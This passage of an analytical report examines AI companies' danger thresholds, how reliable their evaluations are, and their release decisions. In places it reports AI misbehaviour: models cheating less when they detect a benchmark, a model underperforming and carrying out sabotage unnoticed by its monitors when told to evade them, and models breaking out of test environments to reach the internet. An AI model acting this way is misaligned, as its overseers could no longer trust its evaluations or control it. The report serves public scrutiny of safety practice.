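| Judging how viruses and hosts interact | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Anticipating how viruses evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | Not given | 12.58 |

Astra was on the safe side of all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. OpenAI based the thresholds largely on opinion. For three of the tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it said each time that setting a threshold was difficult. For one of these three, on viral evolution, it also used a statistical baseline built from past observations. The threshold for the fourth test, on biological carriers, came from internal and external guidance. OpenAI calls its approach preliminary and expects to change the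 thresholds as it learns more.

The experts probably struggled because it is hard to say whether a program becomes dangerous when its predictions improve from 0.53 to 0.60 on a statistical scale. A scientist can much more easily say whether a colleague would be useful on a project. Nobody appears to have shown that experts accomplish more with a model that scores above these lines than with one that scores below them. Even if all fourteen experts agreed on a figure, they may not have had good grounds for it.

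The two tests that OpenAI is replacing had thresholds of 30% and 90%, set with the help of a survey of 20 experts. Astra scored 0% and 11% on them, and Sol had scored 8% and 14%. Thresholds so far above every model's scores give little warning as models improve. The new thresholds are closer to the models' scores, especially on the biological carriers test, but Astra did no better than Sol on that test.

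Four low scores also cover only part of the Critical threshold. OpenAI chose the tests because it thinks design is one of several important bottlenecks for an expert. If so, a model that is bad at design can't by itself take an expert all the way to a new threat. But the threshold is about helping an expert, who may already have specialised design software and need the model for something else.

These preliminary figures matter a great deal because OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate protections. If a model scored just over the line, the company would have a strong reason to look for faults in the test, so the experts' guesses would face far more scrutiny than if the model had scored just under it.

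### Setting a tolerable risk instead

Other dangerous industries often start by setting a limit on how often an accident may happen. Aviation regulators expect a fault that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers choose parts and back-up systems to meet that figure. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of about one badly damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. A risk threshold for AI would similarly limit how much harm is likely once the protections, users and attackers are taken into account, whereas a capability threshold is based on what a model can do.

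The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would cause. If an attack that would kill 10,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is 10 deaths a year. A new model that makes the attack 20% more likely, even with its protections in place, adds two expected deaths a year. A company could release that model if its limit was five added expected deaths a year, but not if its limit was one.

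A company can also use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. Suppose attacks already cause 10 expected deaths a year, the limit is one more, and the company's protections stop nine in ten attackers. The model could then be capable enough to double the risk without protections, because they would prevent nine of the 10 added deaths. If the protections stopped only half of the attackers, the company would have to act when the unprotected model raised the risk by a fifth, or two deaths. Whether an ability is too dangerous therefore depends partly on the protections around it, which a threshold defined by ability alone doesn't take into account.

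People disagree enormously about the inputs to this calculation. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the model in the example adds 0.02 expected deaths a year. If the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 but the attack would kill a million people, the model adds 200 a year. A reasonable person could defend either estimate, though they differ by a factor of 10,000.

Aircraft engineers can test a part until it breaks and check their predictions against decades of flight records. Mass attacks with biological weapons are so rare that past cases are little help in estimating how often to expect one. Attackers, unlike aircraft parts, also adapt to protections. OpenAI aims to develop safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. But it says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because AI models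 become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

People who agree on every input to a risk calculation might still not accept the result. A certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives have the same expected harm, but many people would do much more to avoid the possible catastrophe. Counting benefits raises another problem. Airline passengers accept a small risk in return for a journey, but the people an AI-assisted attack would kill may never have used the model. A company that subtracts the value of new medicines from the risk of new weapons is therefore weighing one group's gains against another group's danger.

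The companies' policies already contain some of this thinking, but without the arithmetic. Google's Critical level refers to "additional expected harm", which is a probability multiplied by a harm, but gives no figure for either. Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its released models, but the main claims about misaligned models in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "low". Such phrases honestly reflect the uncertainty, but one reader can take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000.

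Rough numbers would still be useful if a company published its assumptions with them. Critics could then see whether they disagreed about the number of attackers, how much the model would help those attackers, or the strength of the protections, and change that figure. But giving a weak estimate to two decimal places could make it look more scientific than an expert's judgment of "probably not".

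### Limits on what gets through

Numerical limits are easier to set for safeguards, since a company can count how often its model answers questions it should refuse. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025, for example, allowed release only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons.

This rule is easy to understand, and a company can't easily explain away a result of 1 in 10. But the percentage means little unless you know which requests are in the test. If a test has 90 blunt requests and 10 disguised ones, a model that answers only 4 of the disguised ones scores 4% and passes. If the test had only the disguised requests, the same model would score 40% and fail.

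A 5% cap on the success rate of single queries also protects much less than it seems to against a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The cap still has some use, because one answer is unlikely to be enough for a weapon.

OpenAI reports a more demanding measure for Astra. Automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes a given number of attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This comes closer to measuring how much effort an attacker needs, which is what matters. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the filters that protect the released product, and reported an improvement over earlier models. OpenAI could make this a release rule by setting the number of attacks the full product must withstand.

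Anthropic uses its own past protections as the standard. For known chemical and biological weapons, it says its filters will be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", programs that screen requests and answers. This prevents the company from quietly weakening its filters, but it doesn't guarantee the same level of safety, because attackers learn and may find it easier to get past the same protections a few years later. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't make guarantees when attackers continually adapt.

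### Fixed rules or overall judgement?

The best argument for fixed lines is that a company chooses them before testing, when it doesn't yet know which answer will delay a valuable product. Once the results are in, it can find a fault in almost any test to justify ignoring it, and the people deciding may sincerely believe that the fault matters. Outsiders can also check whether a company kept to a fixed line, but when the decision is "holistic" they can check little except the company's explanation.

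Critics have made this complaint about OpenAI in particular. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework doesn't specify how much assurance the company needs and so "isn't much of a commitment". In the framework, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it also decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* expresses regret that OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025. OpenAI removed them because they triggered no special protections, but they gave outsiders a scale for comparing models that were still below the line.

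Anthropic's first policy shows what can go wrong with precise rules. It required tests every three months and a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin to allow for models growing more powerful between tests. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported finishing one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving them. The delay broke the rule but produced better evidence. Anthropic also found that it had no reliable way to predict the buffer, so keeping the number in the policy would have given a false sense of precision.

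Anthropic now says it can't specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry require a developer to make a "strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument. It thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough.

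A company can also use its judgement to be more careful than its tests require. By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. OpenAI similarly took a precautionary approach to Astra in biology. Either company could have used the same discretion to reach a more convenient conclusion.

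A workable compromise would make protections easier to add than to relax. A score over the line would automatically trigger stronger protections. Staff could also add protections below the line whenever they were worried, but to relax them above it, they would have to publish the fault they had found in the test and get someone outside the company to agree. The developer would lose time and money to a doubtful test until somebody improved it, and so would have a good reason to build better ones.

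## How far can a test result be trusted?

A test result can understate how dangerous a model is if the testers fail to bring out a dangerous ability it has. It can also overstate the danger if the questions are easier than the real task.

Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous. In a well-run quiz, 19 of those 20 pass, but so do 48 of the 80 harmless models. A model that passes has a 28% chance of being dangerous, not much more than the 20% chance before the quiz. A model that fails has only a 3% chance. If the testers are careless, suppose six dangerous models fail along with 44 harmless ones. A model that fails this quiz has a 12% chance of being dangerous, so a company that treated every failing model as safe would be wrong about one time in eight, compared with one time in 33 for the well-run quiz.

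### When testers don't get the model's best

In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked step-by-step reasoning or best-of-N, a technique in which the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best one. Anthropic judged that it probably hadn't underrated its models by much. It added in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that its tests still showed the models were "sufficiently far from the thresholds".

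That was a reasonable defence in 2024. If a model scores 20% and the threshold is 60%, leaving out a technique that would have added ten percentage points doesn't change the decision. It would change the decision for a model that scores 55%. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that some models had clearly approached its thresholds and that it was unsure whether they had passed them.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises a similar problem with an automated test in which the model designs RNA sequences. Anthropic allowed the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the same task, at specialist wages. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

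They couldn't tell whether the smaller computing budget had lowered the score. Anthropic could find out by running the test at several budgets, as the reviewers suggest. If doubling the budget leaves the score unchanged, more computing time probably won't help. If the score keeps rising, the published result mostly reflects how much computing time the testers chose to allow.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't guarantee its best performance. When OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could predict the effects of changes to a protein, the version without refusals, called "helpful-only", scored 0.35 and another version scored 0.40. On a test about viruses and their hosts, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. OpenAI cautiously used the higher score each time. A company that tested only one version could underrate the model.

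### Leaked answers and accidental clues

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model can solve 40% of problems of a certain kind, but 30 of the 100 problems in a test were in its training data, with solutions. It gets those 30 right from memory and solves 28 of the other 70, for a score of 58%.

OpenAI found signs of this behind Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. On one task, Astra failed to build a working attack from the assigned flaw, which was catalogued in 2023. It then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used it to run its own code on the target. ExploitBench gives full credit for running code, so Astra could get full marks without exploiting the assigned flaw.

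Recalling a published flaw is still a dangerous ability, because many people use software they haven't updated. But it is weak evidence of how the model would do against a fully updated system, where it would have to find a new flaw. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold concerns the ability to find new flaws.

Even unpublished data can overlap with what a model has already seen. For the protein test, OpenAI had unpublished measurements of 411 variants of a human protein, but scientists had already studied some of the variants. OpenAI therefore gave the model the results for about half of them and asked it to predict the rest, keeping the well-studied variants out of the half to be predicted. New test material also becomes less useful once models have trained on it. OpenAI checked Astra's ExploitBench score against newer browser flaws, from June to August 2026, but these will probably be in the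 training data of models released next year.

The software that runs a test can give away answers too. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that exactly one would, but some interim versions worked this out from a variable name in the test software that included the phrase "single_true".

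That clue makes a correct guess much more likely, even without any knowledge of proteins. If any number of the five might bind, there are 31 possible answers, so a random guess has about a 3% chance of being exactly right. Revealing that only one binds raises that chance to 20%. OpenAI's indicative threshold on this test was 30%.

Astra scored 0%, so the clue can't have inflated its result. OpenAI found the problem by analysing the transcripts, which record what the models wrote and did during the test. The scores alone would not have revealed it. When a company publishes only scores, readers have to trust that someone checked the transcripts for problems like this.

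OpenAI retired another test because of how it marked the answers. The model designed DNA sequences, and other AI programs predicted how strongly a protein would bind to each one. Nobody checked those predictions in a laboratory. OpenAI expected that as models improved, it would become harder to tell whether a higher score meant better DNA designs or just a closer match to the marking programs' mistakes.

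### When a test runs out of room

A saturated test can still show that a model is above a threshold, but not how far above. Scores can level off well below 100%, because the answer key is wrong for some questions and others can't be solved with the tools provided. OpenAI found that an older test of AI research skills included problems that the model couldn't have solved under the test conditions. If 15% of a test's questions are unanswerable, a perfect model scores 85%. A threshold of 80% then requires the model to get 94% of the answerable questions right, which is much stricter than the company intended.

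Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests in biology, which the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". It has turned to slower work with experts, who can spot flaws in a plan that no one writing a marking key would have anticipated.

The drawback is that a decision may then depend on a few people. The *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations of Mythos 5.1. It also found no new automated test for Anthropic's higher biology threshold since May 2026. The reviewers still agreed that the model was probably below that threshold, but they were concerned that the same approach would be too shallow for stronger models, especially if companies have less time to test them.

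### What 108 questions can show

A score can be uncertain even when nothing has gone wrong with the test, as Astra's result on published laboratory procedures shows. After the adjustment for refusals, Astra scored 45.4%, equivalent to 49 correct answers out of 108, which was below OpenAI's threshold of 54%.

If the 108 questions are a random sample of all the questions OpenAI could have asked about such procedures, the standard error is the square root of 0.454 × 0.546 ÷ 108, or about 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 9.4 points. Astra's success rate on the full range of questions could therefore be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, and the line falls just inside that range.

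Astra is still probably below the 54% line. A model with a true success rate of 54% would score this badly only about 4% of the time. But the line comes from just 19 scientists, which adds uncertainty. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions, or 432, each written by an expert and checked by others.

Running more tests also raises the chance that at least one gives a wrong result. If a company runs ten independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of putting the model on the wrong side of its threshold, the chance of at least one wrong result is about 40%. This is a good reason for OpenAI to consider its biology tests together instead of relying on any single score.

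Adding questions reduces only this kind of error. If a model was trained on the answers, a test with 10,000 questions will give a more precise result, but it will still be wrong.

### Models that notice the test

Some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently as a result, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it had been given was probably fictional.

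A small experiment by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests how much telling a model that it is being tested can change the result. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered a tempting way to do so. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

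Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six succeeded less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

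When Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that they were in a test, it made no significant difference. Stating the test's true purpose shifted the success rate substantially, and stating a false purpose shifted it substantially in the opposite direction. This may also explain peralice's result, because Fable 5.2 learned from the added line both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

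Both experiments tested how models behave, so their results don't transfer directly to tests of what models know. Recognising a virology quiz doesn't teach a model any virology. The risk is greater for safeguard evaluations, where a model might refuse more carefully because it suspects someone is checking. Models may also be able to underperform on purpose, which would make a low capability score less reassuring. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

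### From proving danger to failing to rule it out

Because of all these errors, companies can't show whether many models are dangerous or not. The original if-then promise didn't settle what to do about these models, because it applied to models that had a dangerous ability. In 2025, three leading developers began adding protections when they couldn't rule out such an ability.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with "ASL-3" protections, the stricter of the two sets it had defined in detail at the time, without having established that the model needed them. According to the model's *System card*, the company couldn't rule out that it gave enough help with weapons to require these protections.

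OpenAI took the same approach in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and complete tasks on a computer. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Machine Herald (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report as describing several releases that year in similar terms.

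Google ran its full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the model seemed exceptionally different from earlier ones, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The company concluded that the model knew enough about some CBRN scenarios to reach its alert threshold, but it needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. Google added protections and released the model on 1 August, before it had settled that question.

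The argument for precaution depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose protections cost a company $5 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $500 million of harm on average. The protections are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. In the first example, a model that failed a well-run quiz still had a 3% chance of being dangerous, so even that result wouldn't justify leaving the protections off.

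The calculation changes if protections become more expensive. Anthropic found the ASL-3 protections affordable but warns that those at higher levels may not be. Protections also burden legitimate users, since a model may refuse a biologist's question because of a danger nobody has demonstrated.

Precaution also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help convince governments and other companies, but it found that its own uncertainty made its public case weak. A company has good reason to protect its own model when it can't rule out a danger, but a government is unlikely to impose costs on a whole industry for that reason.

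Companies don't necessarily apply the same standard of proof at every threshold. With Opus 4, doubt was enough for Anthropic to apply the stricter protections. But it placed Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 below the higher biology threshold, for help with novel weapons, despite doubts about both. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic called its judgement on that model "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It described its judgement on Mythos 5.1 as somewhat uncertain.

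There is a case for treating the two thresholds differently, since the protections for the higher one would probably be much more burdensome. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures in response to both risks. It proposes warning levels between the thresholds, triggered by partial evidence, with the margins fixed in advance. This would make it harder for a company to explain away a worrying result. Someone would still have to set these levels using the same imperfect tests.

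### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the sudden jump

Anthropic faced this decision again in November 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, with stronger biology and cyber safeguards on Fable. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher biology threshold either.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes evidence from the system card. Participants used the model on one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

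That saves a lot of time, but no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model made subtle errors of judgement throughout, such as citing only loosely relevant research and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. The higher threshold is about replacing rare specialists, who are needed for their judgement, so the low feasibility scores are more relevant than the days saved and support Anthropic's conclusion.

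The significant operational problems the teams reported weaken that support, because Anthropic said they did not necessarily reflect the model's ability and had more to do with particular products and tools. If so, better software might have produced better reports from the same model.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold but wanted to know what result would have put it above. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses and that their abilities will suddenly jump, and added, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

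This worry is well founded, because steady progress on the steps of a project can produce a sudden jump in how often the whole project succeeds. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the project about once in 1,000 attempts. If it improves to 80% on each step, it will succeed 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Graders who look only at finished projects would see a modest change from the first improvement and a much larger one from the second, even though the second improvement was half the size.

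Scoring each step separately would give an earlier warning. Anthropic could keep the scores private, since a public list of the steps where models still fail might help an attacker. But tests run before release can't cover better ways of using the model that people invent later. To catch those, Anthropic would have to keep testing released models with the best methods outsiders have found.

### What imperfect tests are still good for

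Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026's conclusion that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct". *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the same report's finding that current techniques often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world.

People have both overestimated and underestimated what AI models can do. Written biology tests led some people to expect more from AI in the 2025 laboratory trial than the beginners achieved with it. A year later, OpenAI underestimated the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. Because the errors run in both directions, a company can't correct for them by raising or lowering every score by a few points. It has to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do for model behavior.

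Even so, a faulty test can show change, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too low will still show that someone is gaining weight. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think beat the best earlier Google model on every outside CBRN benchmark that Google DeepMind reported. Experts also gave it open-ended questions they had used on earlier models, and its answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Multiple-choice tests and expert reviews have different weaknesses, so a finding is more credible when both support it.

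Tests can also help a company decide what to work on first. Astra improved far more on cyber tests than on most biology tests. Even if every score was somewhat wrong, that difference was a sound reason to put extra staff on cyber protections before the release.

Comparisons over time are reliable only if the errors stay roughly the same from one model to the next, and often they don't. Astra's extra refusals, for example, raised some of its adjusted scores without any gain in ability. Scores on a saturated test stay flat even as models improve. When a company replaces a test, it can't compare new results with earlier ones unless it runs the old and new versions side by side for a while. OpenAI ran the two retired biology tests on Astra one last time alongside their replacements.

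## What happens when a model reaches a threshold?

When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company usually still releases it, with stronger protections. It seldom cancels the model, and more often delays the release, restricts the most dangerous features, or adds checks that inconvenience every user.

Anthropic's Mythos models followed this pattern in 2026. The company judged the first one too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When someone asked Fable 5 about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* reported that hackers had tried to get past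 these safeguards before the launch and that, according to Anthropic, none succeeded.

Anthropic had to revisit the decision within weeks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the US government issued an export control directive and that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before restoring access. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the restricted model, to a set of US organisations.

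### What each framework requires

OpenAI's rule depends on whether a model has reached its High or Critical level. The company can't release a High model until its protections have sufficiently reduced the risk. Those protections aren't required earlier because a High model is dangerous mainly in the hands of users. A Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because it could do severe damage without being released if a thief copied its weights or if it attacked outside systems during a test.

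Google's current framework has five steps, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's team. Staff identify a risk, assess how serious it would be without protections, add protections, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether to accept it. Google uses a safety case to argue that the protections have made the risk acceptable. Google has not published a limit on the remaining risk, so the decision depends on how convincing its staff find the argument.

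Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has relied more on public explanation. It still promises filters of a certain strength against known chemical and biological weapons, but much of the policy now covers what the company must disclose. Its Risk Reports discuss each of its protections, including live filters, later monitoring, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security for the model's weights. They then assess the remaining risk. The reports must also describe any gap between the company's own protections and those it recommends for the whole industry.

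Alongside them, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it grades its own progress. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme find together.

Each company decides for itself whether to release a model. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. According to the GovAI analysis, Google mentions escalation procedures but doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

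Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delays described below. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The company's summary of that change doesn't mention a power to stop a release.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the public

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules for network access, isolated testing and protection of the weights. It also extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and tests.

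On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown, citing Astra's results and the Hugging Face break-in. The two-week training pause after the break-in had already halted some of Astra's training. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, with new security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September.

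OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first time it had given a model that rating, and released Astra two days later. A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI had been preparing for a model rated Critical, the highest level of danger in its framework, since its first warning on 7 August, 27 days before it released Astra. Precaution worked as intended in this case, because staff secured the model without waiting for proof. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its protections were good enough, which left outside critics only two days to challenge either conclusion before the public had the model.

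### How strong were the protections?

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra for cyberattacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To test for misuse, it used attempts to talk the model into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An 8.5% failure rate would still be high if refusals were the only protection. OpenAI also uses filters that examine conversations, and it makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Neither of its two September posts gives a failure rate for all these protections together, the figure that would best show how hard the released product is to misuse.

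To test for the second danger, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The same document reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. This makes the earlier result harder to interpret, because a model that reveals less may get fewer flags even if it behaves no better.

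OpenAI notes that these evasions came mostly from tests in which it had told Astra to evade. It found no evidence that the model was hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and its other tests suggest that Astra actually respects restrictions more often than Sol. Even so, one of the protections OpenAI relied on for its most dangerous model had become less dependable.

### What the protections cost users

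OpenAI warned that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

False alarms are more likely to interrupt long tasks. If a monitor wrongly stopped one action in 10,000, a task with 20 actions would have about a 0.2% chance of being interrupted, while a task with 2,000 actions would have about an 18% chance. That false-alarm rate could be a serious nuisance to a company that leaves an agent working overnight, even though someone asking for a recipe would never notice it.

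Monitoring also uses significant computing power, according to OpenAI, which applies it whenever outside users run Astra with tools. A week after the launch, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui doesn't attribute that decision to monitoring, but every check uses capacity that could otherwise serve customers.

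OpenAI says Astra is better than Sol at both handling unsafe requests and not refusing harmless ones. The main drawbacks therefore seem to affect security professionals, people running long tasks, and OpenAI itself.

### Checks before a model leaves the laboratory

Protections that start at release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company now controls models at three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

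In the research stage, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of the isolated environment. If a model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A separate system, Control Room, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

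The automatic pause probably matters more than the 35-second shutdown time. A fast off switch would have made little difference in July because OpenAI took eight days to notice anything unusual.

Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with the internet and company systems. Before public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from this internal use, runs further safety tests and has outsiders test the most capable models. This order makes sense because several months of real work by employees may reveal behaviour that a short test misses. But it also exposes the company's own systems first, so the review before employee use needs to be as serious as the one before release.

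In September, the monitors detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

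During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would be stricter than one based on dangerous scores, because it would apply even if no test had yet given a worrying result.

The Critical rating had also become less unusual. In August, the possibility of that rating alone had interrupted GPT-6.2 Astra's development. By mid-November, EconoTimes reported that both Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had Critical ratings for cybersecurity. Once every leading model has the same rating, OpenAI can no longer use it to identify which of them needs extra protection and has to rely on the reviews between stages instead.

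### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that filter out misuse. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that this had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

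Some coverage merged this with a separate decision about training. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, or how reliably a model follows its developers' intentions and values. No incident prompted the delay, and the company may extend it in January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

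The release pause is close to the original if-then idea because the models had to wait for protections that weren't ready. But Anthropic chose to pause. When it revised its policy in April, it clarified that it could do so whenever it thought that was appropriate, even if no rule required it. Anthropic hasn't said how good the classifiers must become before releases resume, so outsiders can't tell whether it ends the pause because the classifiers have improved or because a competitor has launched something better.

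People disagree about how much the training delay achieves. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an AI Futures Project forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

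Both could be right, since losing six weeks can hurt a company without slowing the whole field by nearly as much. Lifland's estimate also doesn't weaken the case for the release pause, which is meant to prevent misuse. Keeping a model from the public until the filters work could do that even if it didn't delay any future breakthrough.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The same forecasters expect that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, the waits would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. They consider the 14-day wait more valuable than the longer training delay because it would apply to one model after another.

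### Anthropic's weaker promise

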